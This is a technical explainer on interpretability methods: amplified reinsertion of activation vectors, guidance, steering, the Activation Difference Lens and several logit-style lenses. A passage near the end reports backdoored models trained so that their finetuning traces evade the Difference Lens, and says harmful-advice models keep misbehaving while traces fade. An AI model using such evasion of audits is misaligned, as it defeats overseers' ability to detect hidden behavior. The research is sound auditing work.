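This gives v the same length as x wherever v came from, so the user doesn't have to calibrate each source. If v and x are at right angles, the cosine between x′ and v is 0.71. Doubling the strength would raise this cosine to 0.89. When Bauer and colleagues doubled the strength, their overall score improved only slightly, but their score for avoiding hallucinations rose from 79% to 85%.

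Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replace the placeholder's embedding instead. They scale the vector to length 1, then multiply it by roughly the 75th percentile of hidden-state lengths, which makes it much longer than a typical embedding. They suggest that a large multiplier lets the vector pass through the early layers relatively unchanged until it reaches layers that can read it. This is essentially the previous section's explanation, although they haven't studied the mechanism carefully either.

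To find this value, they train the reader twice for each candidate amplifier, once on correct labels and once on shuffled labels, and choose the amplifier with the largest difference in final loss. The reader can learn the style of the answers from shuffled labels but nothing about individual vectors, so the difference mainly reflects information from the vectors. The same comparison for αv + b would show how much of the gain from the offset b comes from learning that style.

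These rules come from readers that could adapt to their amplifier during training. For an untrained model, they are best used as a starting point for a search.

### A practical order of steps

1. Measure the typical length n of hidden states at ordinary word positions, leaving out the first token. Use the insertion layer if the vector goes in after the first layer or two. For layer 0, use the layer that the vector came from, because embeddings can be very short.

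2. Start with α₀ = n / ‖v‖. If hidden states have a length of about 35, as in the middle of Llama 3.1 8B, and an MLP output has a length of 4, α₀ is about 9. For a hidden state, α₀ will often be close to 1.

3. Try values that differ by a constant factor, such as α₀ multiplied by ¼, ½, 1, 2, 4 and 8. Equal steps would waste attempts at the high end, where going from 100 to 110 changes very little.

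4. Generate several descriptions at each value and look for neighboring values that give the same content in different words. Contradictory descriptions suggest that α is too low, and definitions that fit anything suggest that it is too high. Agreement alone isn't enough, because a model can repeat a default answer, so run an unrelated vector of the same length through the same prompt.

5. With too many vectors to read by hand, use self-similarity and entropy to make a shortlist. Set the thresholds separately for each layer, using vectors whose meaning is already known.

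6. For an SAE direction, write texts from each candidate description and check which ones activate the feature. Score the chosen description on a new set of texts.

7. If no range of amplifiers gives consistent descriptions, try the repetition prompt or another insertion layer before increasing α further. With many labelled vectors of the same kind, train αv + b. On one set of SAE features, the gains became small after 20,000 to 30,000 examples.

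8. Report every amplifier tried, along with the descriptions that didn't fit.

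## Amplified differences in guidance, steering and model comparison

An MLP output is the difference between the residual stream after the MLP and the stream before it. To support amplifying this difference, Jacobi and Niv describe Superscopes as a variant of classifier-free guidance, in which image generators amplify a similar difference to follow their prompts more closely. The comparison is only partly accurate, and the inaccurate part suggests another way to insert an MLP output.

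### Classifier-free guidance

An image generator such as Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps. At each step, a network predicts the noise ε in the current image. With classifier-free guidance, the network makes this prediction twice, once with the text prompt and once without it, and the program combines the two:

ε = ε_uncond + w(ε_cond − ε_uncond)

The number w is the guidance scale. At w = 0, the prompt has no effect. At w = 1, the unconditional terms cancel, leaving the ordinary prediction with the prompt. Above 1, the result exaggerates whatever the prompt changed. For example, if the prediction is (2, 1) without the prompt and (3, 3) with it, the difference is (1, 2), and w = 3 gives (5, 7). The method is called classifier-free because it doesn't need a separate classifier to push the image toward the prompt.

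Jacobi and Niv show Stable Diffusion images for the prompt "dog" at several scales. A higher scale emphasizes the dog more, but a very high one makes the image worse. They see the same pattern in their descriptions of "Red Hot Chili Peppers" as the amplifier increases. They also see a formal similarity, in that m = h − r is the shift that takes the stream from r to h, just as ε_cond − ε_uncond is the shift that the prompt causes.

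### What the analogy leaves out

Guidance adds the amplified difference back to a base, the unconditional prediction. Superscopes inserts the amplified difference alone. The exact counterpart of guidance would be

g(α) = r + α(h − r) = r + αm

Superscopes uses the same formula with zero in place of r.

A two-dimensional example shows how much this matters. Let the first coordinate stand for "place in Britain" and the second for "royal title". Suppose r = (4, 0) and m = (0, 1), so h = (4, 1).

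| α | Superscopes: αm | Guidance: r + αm | Cosine between r + αm and m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (4, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | (0, 1) | (4, 1) | 0.24 |
| 4 | (0, 4) | (4, 4) | 0.71 |
| 12 | (0, 12) | (4, 12) | 0.95 |

The neutral setting for guidance is α = 1, which gives h, an ordinary hidden state that the model can usually describe. In Superscopes, the same setting gives m, the vector that the model failed to interpret and described as a car company.

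Varying α over positive values changes the length of αm but not its direction, and normalization removes the difference in length from the first block's input. The direction of r + αm turns from r toward m as α grows, so even the first block's input changes. The learned offset b in the map αv + b has the same effect, but r comes from the same token as m.

The guided version could also reveal what an MLP removes. In an earlier example, r was 5a + 4b and m was −3b, where a stood for the title and b for the place. The guided vector is then 5a + (4 − 3α)b. The place is strong at α = 0, weak at α = 1 and gone at α = 4/3. If the description stopped mentioning Britain as α increased, that would suggest the MLP had removed it. Inserting −3αb alone can't show this at any α.

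The disadvantage is that r has content of its own, so a correct description of r + αm might come entirely from r. To check this, a researcher would have to compare descriptions across values of α, then replace m with a random vector of the same length and see whether the description changes in the same way. Nobody seems to have published such a test on MLP outputs.

The two differences also have different origins. Guidance runs the same network twice on the same noisy image and changes only the prompt, so the user knows what the difference represents. The difference between h and r is whatever one MLP block added, and the researcher wants to find out what it means. A closer parallel to guidance would be to take the hidden state at "Wales" in "Diana, Princess of Wales" and subtract the hidden state at "Wales" alone. That difference would contain what the earlier words contributed.

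Amplified hidden states fit the analogy even less well, because αh involves no subtraction. The success of guidance in image generation is not evidence that a difference becomes readable when inserted without its base, though the analogy may have been a good source of ideas.

### A trial of guidance on descriptions

*Self-explaining SAE features* tried real guidance, but applied it to the words of the description rather than to the inserted vector. The conditional case used the usual prompt with an SAE direction in the placeholder's position. The unconditional case used the normalized average of the model's word embeddings in that position.

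Guidance for text usually works on the log-probabilities of the next token t:

score(t) = log P_u(t) + w(log P_c(t) − log P_u(t))

P_c is the probability with the feature inserted, and P_u is the probability with the neutral vector inserted. Guidance uses the contrast between them to choose the words of a description. In principle this should help with vague definitions, because a phrase like "something specific" is about as likely with the feature as without it. The relevancy score in SelfIE uses a similar contrast to judge a finished description.

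With some invented probabilities, we can see both why this might work and how it could fail. The last three columns give the relative weight of each word, which is P_c^w / P_u^(w−1):

| Next word | P_c | P_u | w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "specific" | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| "royal" | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1 | 10 |
| a stray word fragment | 0.001 | 0.000005 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 40 |

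Without guidance, the vague word scores highest. At w = 2, "royal" scores highest. At w = 3, a fragment scores highest, although it was very unlikely both with and without the feature, because it was less unlikely with the feature.

Guidance didn't significantly improve the descriptions, and they got worse at scales above 2. The team reports this without figures. The decline is consistent with the problem in the table, but the average embedding may also have been a poor neutral case, since the model might treat it as a word with its own meaning. Nobody inserted r + αm, so the trial gives little evidence about it.

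### Steering as a way of reading

Steering is closer to guidance than Superscopes is, because it keeps the base. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen use a typical formula:

h′ = h + c · v/‖v‖

The researcher adds the direction v, scaled to length c, to the hidden state h at every token of the prompt and the answer. The prompt is an ordinary one, such as a request for a recipe, and doesn't ask about v. The researcher then infers what v means from how the answer changes.

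Reinsertion is better for naming what a vector represents, because the target prompt is a direct request for that name and the model answers with a phrase rather than a set of texts to compare. It also suits a vector recorded at one token, whose content may have little influence on what the model writes next. Steering is better for properties that are hard to define, such as tone, format or a tendency to refuse. It doesn't require the model to describe its own vector, and it gives evidence about what the vector does.

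The texts that activate a feature and the effects of steering with it can suggest different meanings. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen cite earlier work which found that features rarely score well both at responding to particular inputs and at affecting outputs. They give the example of a feature in Gemma 2 2B, labelled "AI self-disclaimer" because of the texts that activate it most. Steering against this feature with c = −200 removed the disclaimers, as expected from the label, but the model also began to answer in a collective "we" voice, which the label doesn't explain. The answers were coherent by every measure used in the paper, which makes this a clearer example than the contemplative voice found in Qwen.

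The label describes when the feature is active, while steering shows what happens when someone changes it. A description from reinsertion could agree with the label without indicating the "we" voice. A researcher who wants to predict behavior should therefore steer at several strengths, because one strength may show only one of the effects.

Steering also requires checking that the text is still coherent. With another Qwen feature, labelled "metaphysical questions", the model's output broke down in a way that looked like a similar switch. Common detectors, which look for repeated loops and abnormal length, did not flag degeneration at some settings where the variety of words had fallen to a third of normal.

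Even when a vector has a coherent effect, other vectors might also produce it. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared its calibrated steering vectors with others of the same length, because the calibrated vectors were much larger than the natural changes in the models' activations. In a Llama model, the vector for the intended task had a normalized effect of 0.824, compared with −0.028 for another task's vector and −0.316 for a random one. In another setting, the other task's vector worked about as well as the intended one (0.665 against 0.544). Steering at the natural scale had almost no effect, so an amplified vector can change an answer without reproducing anything the model normally does.

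### Reading the difference between two models

The best-tested use of amplified differences combines reinsertion with steering. It compares a model before and after finetuning (further training on a smaller dataset) to find out what the finetuning was about without seeing the data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) call their method the Activation Difference Lens in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*.

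They run both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary text that has nothing to do with the finetuning. At each of the first five token positions, they record the hidden state in the middle layer of each model, subtract, and average over the samples:

δ_j = average of (h_finetuned,j − h_original,j)

The result is five vectors, one for each position j. Most of the difference on any one text presumably depends on that text. If these text-specific parts are independent, averaging over 10,000 samples makes them about 100 times smaller, while a shift that occurs on every text keeps its full size.

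They read a vector by reinsertion using the copying prompt from *Patchscopes*, which contains pairs such as "man → man", and put the vector in place of the question mark at the end. The finetuned model then predicts the next token. The example words influenced the predictions, so they use three versions of the prompt and keep only tokens that rank among the top 16,384 in all three. They also apply the logit lens to each vector, which gave similar but weaker results.

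Minder and colleagues scale δ_j to the average length of the finetuned model's hidden states at that layer, then multiply it by each of 30 factors between 0.5 and 200. GPT-5 mini picks the factor whose resulting tokens include the largest set of words with related meanings. This doesn't require a known answer, but it could favor a coherent set of words that has nothing to do with the finetuning. When three different models chose the factor, their choices correlated only moderately, at 0.46 to 0.65.

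For steering, they add the rescaled difference at every token while the finetuned model answers 20 unrelated requests. They use a binary search between 0 and 100 to find the largest strength at which the model remains coherent. They test each strength on ten answers and accept it if GPT-5 nano judges at least eight of them coherent. They then run a shorter search on two more prompts and average the three results.

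One example is a version of Qwen2.5 7B that had learned to express a love of cats from training only on sequences of numbers. Reinsertion produced tokens such as "cat", "kitty" and "tiger", and steering brought cats into a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. For a model trained on false advice about baking, the tokens included "Culinary", and the steered answers resembled a baking manual.

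Across the types of models tested, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the finetuning at the best position. Inserting the average hidden state of either model instead of the difference produced far fewer relevant tokens. This is a useful control because the vector is inserted into the finetuned model, which might produce tokens about its training topic whatever vector it receives. But the experiments don't compare the scaled difference with the unscaled one, so they don't measure how much the scaling contributes.

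*RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), a study of image generators, gives some idea of when a longer vector is enough. It tried to reproduce the effect of reinforcement learning by adding constant vectors to a model's activations. On PickScore, a measure of how much people would prefer an image, the averaged difference had nearly the right direction but was too short. Rescaling it gave a gain of 1.231, close to the 1.416 from a vector fitted by training. On a test of rendering text in images, the part of the fitted vector perpendicular to the averaged difference kept 96% of the gain, so amplifying the average could hardly have recovered it. A higher guidance scale achieved less than 30% of the gain from the steering vectors.

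### How well an investigator can use the readings

Relevant tokens are useful only if someone who doesn't know the purpose of the finetuning can interpret them. Minder and colleagues therefore gave the readings to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out that purpose. The agent received the top tokens for all five positions and a steered and an unsteered answer to each of the 20 requests. In some versions, it could also send a limited number of prompts to both models. The baseline agents received ordinary answers to the same requests but no readings.

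The test covered 33 finetuned models, based on seven original models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Of these, 20 had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had been finetuned on harmful advice, which made them misbehave more generally, six played a game in which they hinted at a secret word, and one was the model that loved cats. GPT-5 mini, given the correct answers, graded each report from 1 to 5. For the false facts, a report had to identify the general topic to get a 2 and specific claims to get a higher grade.

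| Agent | Prompts allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the readings | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With the readings | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without the readings | 50 | 39% | 1% |

An agent that saw only the readings did much better than one that could question the models 50 times. The questioning agent did well on the secret-word models, whose answers make it plain that they are playing a game.

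According to the abstract, the readings make the agent over 30 times better at identifying specific details. That ratio compares success rates of 30% with the readings and 1% for the baseline, so it would shrink considerably if the baseline succeeded slightly more often. With a weaker agent, GPT-5 Chat, a single run gave 60% and 6%, a tenfold difference. The readings' advantage in identifying the general topic is more dependable. When Minder and colleagues repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent and with other graders, the readings were still the main reason for better grades.

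The result is more encouraging than the earlier one for Wikipedia topics, where plain scaling rarely found the exact topic. But here the reader only has to produce related words, the agent can combine five readings with steered text, and finetuning seems to leave an unusually strong signal. So the result doesn't show that reinsertion can describe every difference between two activations.

### Why the traces exist and what removes them

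A model trained on false baking advice has traces of baking in its internal vectors even during the first few words of an unrelated text. Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. All the training documents share a topic, so the model can reduce its loss by representing that topic all the time, whatever the text is about.

To test this, they removed the effect of finetuning along one direction. Let P be the projection onto δ, which picks out the part of a vector that lies along it:

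P = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖²

They replace the finetuned model's hidden state with

h̃ = P h_original + (I − P) h_finetuned

where I is the identity matrix. This takes the component along δ from the original model and everything else from the finetuned one. Multiplying δ by a constant doesn't change P, so the test needs no amplifier, and its result can't be an effect of an unusually long vector.

If the model is overfitting, removing the shift should make it worse at predicting the finetuning data and better at predicting other text. The first prediction held for all three models tested, small versions of Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. The second held for Qwen and Llama. In Gemma, the loss on other text increased slightly, but about as much as it did for control directions. Finetuning had changed Gemma's activations so much that replacing part of them along any direction was disruptive. Each control direction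 was the difference between the original model's activations at two random positions, because a completely random direction might be one that the model hardly uses.

Overfitting to one topic should also decrease when the training data is more varied. Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary text into a set of 40,000 documents about a false fact. Even a tenth as much ordinary text weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts the agent could no longer identify the topic reliably. With twice as much, steering had little effect beyond the baseline in any of the three models, though some relevant tokens remained in Qwen. Llama lost its traces with the smallest amount of ordinary text, but it also learned the false facts less well. This trade-off was much milder in the other two models. Training on fewer documents also weakened the traces, but again the models learned the false facts less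 well.

Removing the span of the five difference vectors from the middle layer throughout finetuning was less effective, reducing the traces only modestly. The model may have learned to represent the topic along other directions, which would then appear in a new comparison.

Mixing in unrelated conversations weakened the traces in the models trained on harmful advice, but the agent still did better than the strongest baseline. The models also continued to misbehave, so a model can keep a problematic behavior while the evidence for it becomes harder to read.

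The method is much less informative about ordinary training. Comparing pretrained models with their chat versions produced no clear traces. Three image-and-text models finetuned on biomedical, food and satellite images showed very weak traces, although the agent could sometimes still identify the domain. The method would therefore probably find less in a commercial model with varied training data than it did in the 33 test models.

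Someone who wants to hide a finetune can also exploit this dependence on ordinary text. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) trained models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that appear only in response to a trigger. They penalized the models for giving the backdoor's words any probability on inputs without the trigger. The words that would have identified the backdoor then fell far down the Activation Difference Lens's list of tokens.

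## What amplified readings show that the logit lens does not

The logit lens takes one matrix multiplication per vector and no second prompt. Amplified reinsertion requires generating an answer for every amplifier, so it is only worth using if the answers contain something that the logit lens does not show.

### Why amplification does nothing for the logit lens

The logit lens normalizes a vector and multiplies it by the output matrix U. This normalization cancels a positive α just as the normalization before each block does:

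softmax(N(αv) · U) = softmax(N(v) · U)

Multiplying an MLP output by a thousand therefore leaves its probabilities unchanged, apart from the effect of the tiny constant in the denominator.

If we leave out the normalization, every logit becomes α times as large. This changes the probabilities but not their order. Suppose a vector gives three tokens the logits 2, 1 and 0:

| α | "car" | "royal" | "princess" |
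|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 3 | 95.0% | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| 9 | 99.99% | 0.01% | under 0.001% |

Amplifying a vector only makes the logit lens's top token look more certain. If "car" is the wrong reading, it stays on top at every α. *Query Lens* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about sparse autoencoder features, where a stronger activation rescales the logits without changing their ranking. The ranking can change with α in the guidance formula r + αm, because there α changes the vector's direction.

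Reinserting a vector at the last layer is equivalent to applying the logit lens, so any improvement from amplifying the vector must come from the layers that process it after insertion. This agrees with the earlier derivation, in which α determines how long a vector survives the updates of later blocks. Amplification should therefore matter less at later insertion layers. Jacobi and Niv inserted their vectors at early layers, so their results don't test this prediction.

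### The outputs of single blocks

Jacobi and Niv's model described unamplified MLP outputs as nonsense, but researchers had been getting sensible readings of MLP outputs from the logit lens for years. Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, credits this to work by Geva and colleagues from 2021 and 2022, which treated the MLP block as a memory. Besides the key that determines its response, each neuron has a value, which it adds to the residual stream in proportion to that response. With aᵢ for the response of neuron i and vᵢ for its value, the MLP output and its logits are

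m = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …

m · U = a₁(v₁ · U) + a₂(v₂ · U) + …

So a researcher can trace the promoted tokens back to individual neurons.

In 2023, Nina, a participant in the MATS program, applied the logit lens to Llama 2 7B, decoding the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks separately as well as the hidden states. The separate outputs were interpretable too, most clearly in the attention block of layer 24, whose decoded output repeatedly included countries and places. After "Pineapples are a delicious fruit", it included Hawaii, although the model went on to write about eating pineapples fresh or cooking with them.

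One of these readings also helped predict where an intervention would work. The relevant context for "The capital of Germany is" first became visible in layer 14. When Nina mixed in attention activations from "Croissant, Cheese, Baguette" at that layer, the model continued with "the city of Paris". The same change at layer 13 produced "the most popular city in the world".

Nina judged these readings by eye and gave no success rates. Jacobi and Niv report that plain reinsertion fails on attention outputs, so the logit lens may work better on those. The readings are evidence against the idea that the features in a block's output are too weak to detect. The logit lens ignores a vector's length and still finds meaningful tokens in it.

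### What a list of tokens leaves out

For "Red Hot Chili Peppers", the amplified MLP output gave "Rock band" and "Band from California". The logit lens could at best have returned separate tokens such as "band", "album" and "California", without showing how they are related. Many names also take several tokens, and the lens scores each token on its own. A generated description can spell out a full name or a definition because the model generates each word based on the words before it. For the same reason, the description can add facts that the vector doesn't contain, which a ranked list of tokens can't do.

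The logit lens also measures only what a vector would contribute to the next token if no layers remained, which Lee and colleagues call its direct effect. A vector also has indirect effects when later layers use it to compute something else. For example, a vector for "Dallas" may let later layers retrieve "Texas" even if it does not directly promote the word "Texas".

In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) measured how far these effects diverge in Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. For each of 203 words, they compared the direction the output matrix uses to score the word with the direction that later layers, on average, turn into the word. The mean cosine between them was 0.06 at layer 8, 0.31 at layer 20 and 0.79 at layer 33.

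The two directions also worked better for different interventions. In one task, the model had to complete "Q: France / A:" with the capital. Adding the output direction for another capital at the last token changed the answer for at least 90% of items from layer 7 onward, while the other direction did so only from layer 28. But when Zahedi and colleagues swapped one country for another at the country's token in layer 20, the model answered with the new country's capital in 2% of cases using the output direction and 73% using the other. This suggests that the middle layers store a country in a form that later layers can use but the output matrix mostly can't. Reinsertion passes the vector through those later layers, so it may reveal information stored in that form.

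Some concepts may have no word. Oskin trained transformers whose MLP units are built from values between 0 and 1, which makes it easier to tell what a unit responds to. Most of these values responded selectively, but only about half of the units had outputs that decoded to a category of words. The rest tended to represent abstract concepts in the middle layers. The proportion could be different in an ordinary transformer. In principle, a generated phrase can express such a concept. For example, the trained adapter produced a description of event listeners in code, although plain scaling produced a description of a physical device for the same feature.

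A word's absence from the logit lens output is also weak evidence that the vector lacks the information. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, showed images to models that process both pictures and text, and asked whether a certain object was present. They then trained probes to recover other facts about the image. Probes on the hidden states recovered nearly every attribute tested, including the colors of objects that the question didn't mention. Probes on the logits for "yes" and "no" recovered mainly what affected the answer, such as noise in the image, and probes on the logits for more tokens recovered more. The same caution applies to reinsertion, because a ten-word description drastically condenses a vector with thousands of coordinates.

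### The unstated link in two-hop questions

The strongest evidence that reinsertion can reveal hidden content comes from questions that require two facts. Completing "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of" requires knowing that Plato wrote the book and that he was born in Athens. Llama 3.1 8B answers "Athens" immediately, so "Plato" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

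*Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* took such questions from a dataset called TwoHopFact. It kept those for which the model could name the link when asked directly and could also answer the full question without writing out any reasoning. This left 5,546 questions, 12% of the dataset, from which the paper sampled 500. It recorded hidden states at all 32 layers and about 20 token positions, and generated ten descriptions of each state, for a total of 3.2 million. A question counted as a success if any of its roughly 6,400 descriptions contained the link or another name for it.

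| Map applied to the hidden state | Questions with at least one success |
|---|---|
| Plain scaling | 282 of 500 (56.4%) |
| Adapter trained on SAE labels | 332 of 500 (66.4%) |
| Adapter trained on Wikipedia topics | 455 of 500 (91.0%) |

The success rate per description was much lower. Among the questions where both plain scaling and the Wikipedia adapter succeeded, the link appeared in 0.38% of descriptions with plain scaling (about 24 of the 6,400) and 4.26% with the adapter (about 273). Low rates are partly expected, because the model can't infer Plato before it reaches "Republic", and many later positions and layers may not represent him either. But someone who didn't already know the link would have to find those 24 descriptions among thousands, and with so many attempts some successes could be luck. The adapter trained on SAE labels often failed by naming the current word of the prompt.

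The model could also supply the name from its own knowledge during the second run. A vector that represents only the book might lead the model to write "a dialogue by Plato", even if the first run never represented Plato. The Wikipedia adapter may encourage such answers, because the instructions for writing its training labels gave "the author of Die Lorelei" as a good label for the poet Heinrich Heine. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. The paper also doesn't state which amplifier plain scaling used in this test, so we can't tell from the 56.4% how much amplification helped.

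The paper reports no logit-lens baseline for these questions, but there is reason to think one would have done fairly well. Zahedi and colleagues tested questions such as the capital of the state containing Dallas. At the last token, the logit lens ranked the unnamed state among its top five words from about layer 25, before the capital appeared. In another experiment, they asked Gemma to reason step by step and checked whether a lens ranked the final answer first anywhere in the question, before any reasoning. On questions that required two facts, the logit lens ranked the answer first for 39% of those the model later got right, while a plausible wrong answer came first in at most 5% of cases. The Jacobian lens, a newer method described below, reached 43%. If success at any layer and position counts, the logit lens may therefore perform much closer to better methods than its poor readings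 of early layers suggest.

### The tuned lens

Written out, the tuned lens is

p = softmax(N(Ah + b) · U)

Training fits the matrix A and the offset b at each layer so that p matches the model's final prediction. Because b doesn't grow with the vector, this lens does respond to amplification. Multiplying h by α has the same effect as dividing b by α:

N(αAh + b) = N(Ah + b/α)

The reading of a short vector, such as an MLP output, may therefore come mostly from b, which is the same for every input. The influence of b disappears as α grows.

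Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found this kind of problem in Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first third of the layers, the tuned lens's matrix A changed the vectors very little. The tuned lens predicted the output better than the logit lens almost entirely because of the constant b, which favors tokens that usually come next, regardless of the vector. At those layers, a large α would make b negligible and turn the tuned lens back into something close to the logit lens.

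In later layers, the tuned lens tended to show the final answer instead of the intermediate step. For a question whose unstated link was Mars and whose answer was "red", it gave "red" from 38% of the way through the model onward, and "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks, if at all. This is because the tuned lens is trained to predict the model's output rather than the steps leading to it. It worked better on Oskin's modified transformers, where it revealed the computation behind a completion several layers earlier than the logit lens did.

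In *Patchscopes*, plain reinsertion outperformed the tuned lens, but the test measured only how well each method predicted the model's final output, so the result doesn't show which method is better at finding intermediate steps.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues designed the Jacobian lens to find what a vector disposes the model to say, either now or later in the text. A Jacobian is a matrix that describes how a small change in each coordinate of one vector changes each coordinate of another. For each layer ℓ, they compute

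J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t)

where t is the position of the intermediate vector and t′ is the same position or a later one. They average over positions and over 1,000 texts, which removes effects that occur only in a particular context. The reading is then

p = softmax(N(J_ℓ h) · U)

The matrix J_ℓ stands in for all the remaining layers. If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, the formula becomes the logit lens. The formula has no offset, so α again cancels.

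This lens recovers unstated steps without generating a description. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it gives "spider" in the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5. For the expression (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, it shows 21, 42 and 49 in Claude Opus 4.5. Each number reaches the top of the ranking at a later layer than the one before.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six kinds of prompt with a known intermediate word, including two-hop questions, arithmetic and rhyming poems. The Jacobian lens ranked the intermediate word higher than the other two did on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-hop questions and word associations, and substantial for the other four. The tuned lens came last, and recovered almost none of the intermediate words for poems and word associations. The comparison didn't include reinsertion.

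The two-hop questions in *MicroLens* show a larger difference in the layer at which each lens reveals the information. At the token for a US city, the name of its state, which the question left out, entered the Jacobian lens's top five words at a median of layer 7 and the logit lens's at layer 22. No wrong state entered either lens's top five there. For cities outside the US, the country appeared at layer 15 with the Jacobian lens and layer 24 with the logit lens. These figures come from one model and 55 questions that it answered correctly.

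"Texas" at layer 7 might be a general association with Dallas that plays no part in answering the question, just as "Plato" might be an association with *The Republic*. To test whether the model uses the state, Zahedi and colleagues swapped it for another at the city token, using directions from the Jacobian lens. The model then named the new state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs, compared with 38% for directions from the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues ran a similar test on 50 two-hop prompts. Their swaps produced the expected new answer for 54% of prompts in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate word took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model uses the intermediate word as a step toward the answer.

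A reading can be correct even where the model doesn't use the information. In Gemma, "Texas" also became visible at the last token from layer 23, but swapping the state for another one there produced the new state's capital in at most 8% of pairs. Swapping "Texas" for "California" in the Dallas question made the model answer "California" instead of "Sacramento". The reinsertion experiment didn't include a swap test, so finding "Plato" in a description doesn't establish that the model used Plato to reach Athens.

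The Jacobian lens also has weaknesses. Its readings are mostly noise in about the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers. In its basic form, it has one direction per vocabulary token, so it can't identify a concept that takes several tokens, although Gurnee and colleagues describe an extension for this. It also averages over texts, which works poorly for words with many meanings. In Gemma's layer 4, the lens ranked words from antonym and translation tasks only about 200th at their own tokens, whereas it ranked countries first or second from layer 1 onward.

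### Query Lens

*Query Lens* is a method for interpreting the features of a sparse autoencoder. It also accounts for the layers that follow, but it uses their Jacobians on a specific input instead of an average over many texts. If two blocks with Jacobians J₁ and J₂ remain after a feature direction v, it computes

(I + J₂)(I + J₁)v = v + J₁v + J₂v + J₂J₁v

and multiplies the result by the output matrix. The logit lens keeps only the first term, v. The others describe what happens when the first block, the second block or both in turn respond to v.

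A second version starts from the encoder direction, which determines when the feature is active, and works backward to the input embeddings. It returns the tokens that would activate the feature most if they replaced the current input token.

Lee and colleagues scored each method's list of top 25 tokens in two ways. For the output score, they found the 25 tokens that steering with the feature promotes most and measured what share of them were on the list. For the input score, they did the same with the tokens that most strongly activate the feature in real sentences. For each score, the table shows results for the better version of each lens.

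| Model | Output score: logit lens | Output score: tuned lens | Output score: Query Lens | Input score: logit lens | Input score: Query Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12.6% | 12.0% | 15.2% | 11.7% | 39.3% |
| Gemma 3 270M | 6.1% | 5.4% | 10.6% | 2.1% | 21.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8% | 7.8% | 9.3% | 1.7% | 14.1% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 8.3% | 8.1% | 9.4% | 3.6% | 21.7% |

Query Lens did much better than the logit lens at finding inputs that activate a feature, but only slightly better on outputs. Even its best output score amounts to finding about four of the 25 promoted tokens. Its advantage grew with the number of layers between the feature and the end of the model being read, as we would expect if those layers cause the difference.

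The tuned lens was no better than the logit lens here. Lee and colleagues think this is because it was trained on complete hidden states, while a single feature direction has a different length and structure. Their formula does not amplify the direction. Scaling the direction to the length of a hidden state might fix the mismatch in length, but not in structure.

Amplifying v can't change the ranking in Query Lens, because its Jacobians treat the later layers as linear. But one of the baselines runs the actual layers with the feature's activation set to 1, 5 or 10, and ranks tokens by how much their logits change. As the activation increased, the output score rose from 5.9% to 8.9% and then 9.7% in Gemma 3 270M, but fell slightly in GPT-2 Small, from 13.6% to 12.7%. The score is based on steering at several strengths, so some agreement with readings taken at similar strengths is expected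 by construction. Still, the results show that a vector's strength can affect a reading when the actual layers process it, and that the best strength depends on the model.

### What amplified readings still offer

The methods differ as follows in what they return and in how they respond to an amplifier:

| Method | Result | Effect of a larger α | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Ranked tokens | None on the ranking | None |
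| Tuned lens | Ranked tokens | Reduces the influence of the learned offset | Train a matrix and an offset for each layer |
| Jacobian lens | Ranked tokens | None on the ranking | Average the Jacobians for each layer |
| Query Lens | Ranked tokens that activate a feature or that it promotes | None on the ranking | Compute Jacobians on a reference input |
| Amplified reinsertion | A generated description | Can change the whole description | Choose a target prompt and an amplifier |

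Reinsertion is no longer the only way to find an unstated link, because the Jacobian lens can find one too. The Jacobian lens gives a list of tokens, so it can't produce a fluent story as generated text can, and its directions can also be used to test whether the link matters. Reading an MLP output was never unique to amplification either, since the logit lens could already do it.

Reinsertion still has the advantage of producing phrases, which suit multi-token names, relations and definitions. It also lets a researcher ask a particular question about the vector, whereas a lens returns the same ranking of tokens whatever the researcher wants to know. In the TextWorld experiment, for instance, the target prompt asked whether an object was open or closed.

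Reinsertion also has the advantage of using the model's actual layers instead of a linear approximation to them. This mattered in Gemma's antonym and translation tasks, where swaps along the Jacobian lens's directions almost never worked. But when Zahedi and colleagues copied the whole vector from a prompt containing the new word, the model gave that word's antonym in 80% of cases and its translation in 88%. This is the same operation as plain reinsertion, although these prompts didn't ask for a description. The vectors therefore contained the words in a form that the later layers could use, even though the Jacobian lens's averaged matrix didn't capture them.

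Reinsertion has these advantages with or without amplification. Amplification might extend them to vectors with small norms, such as MLP outputs, but the direct evidence for this is still limited to Jacobi and Niv's small study.

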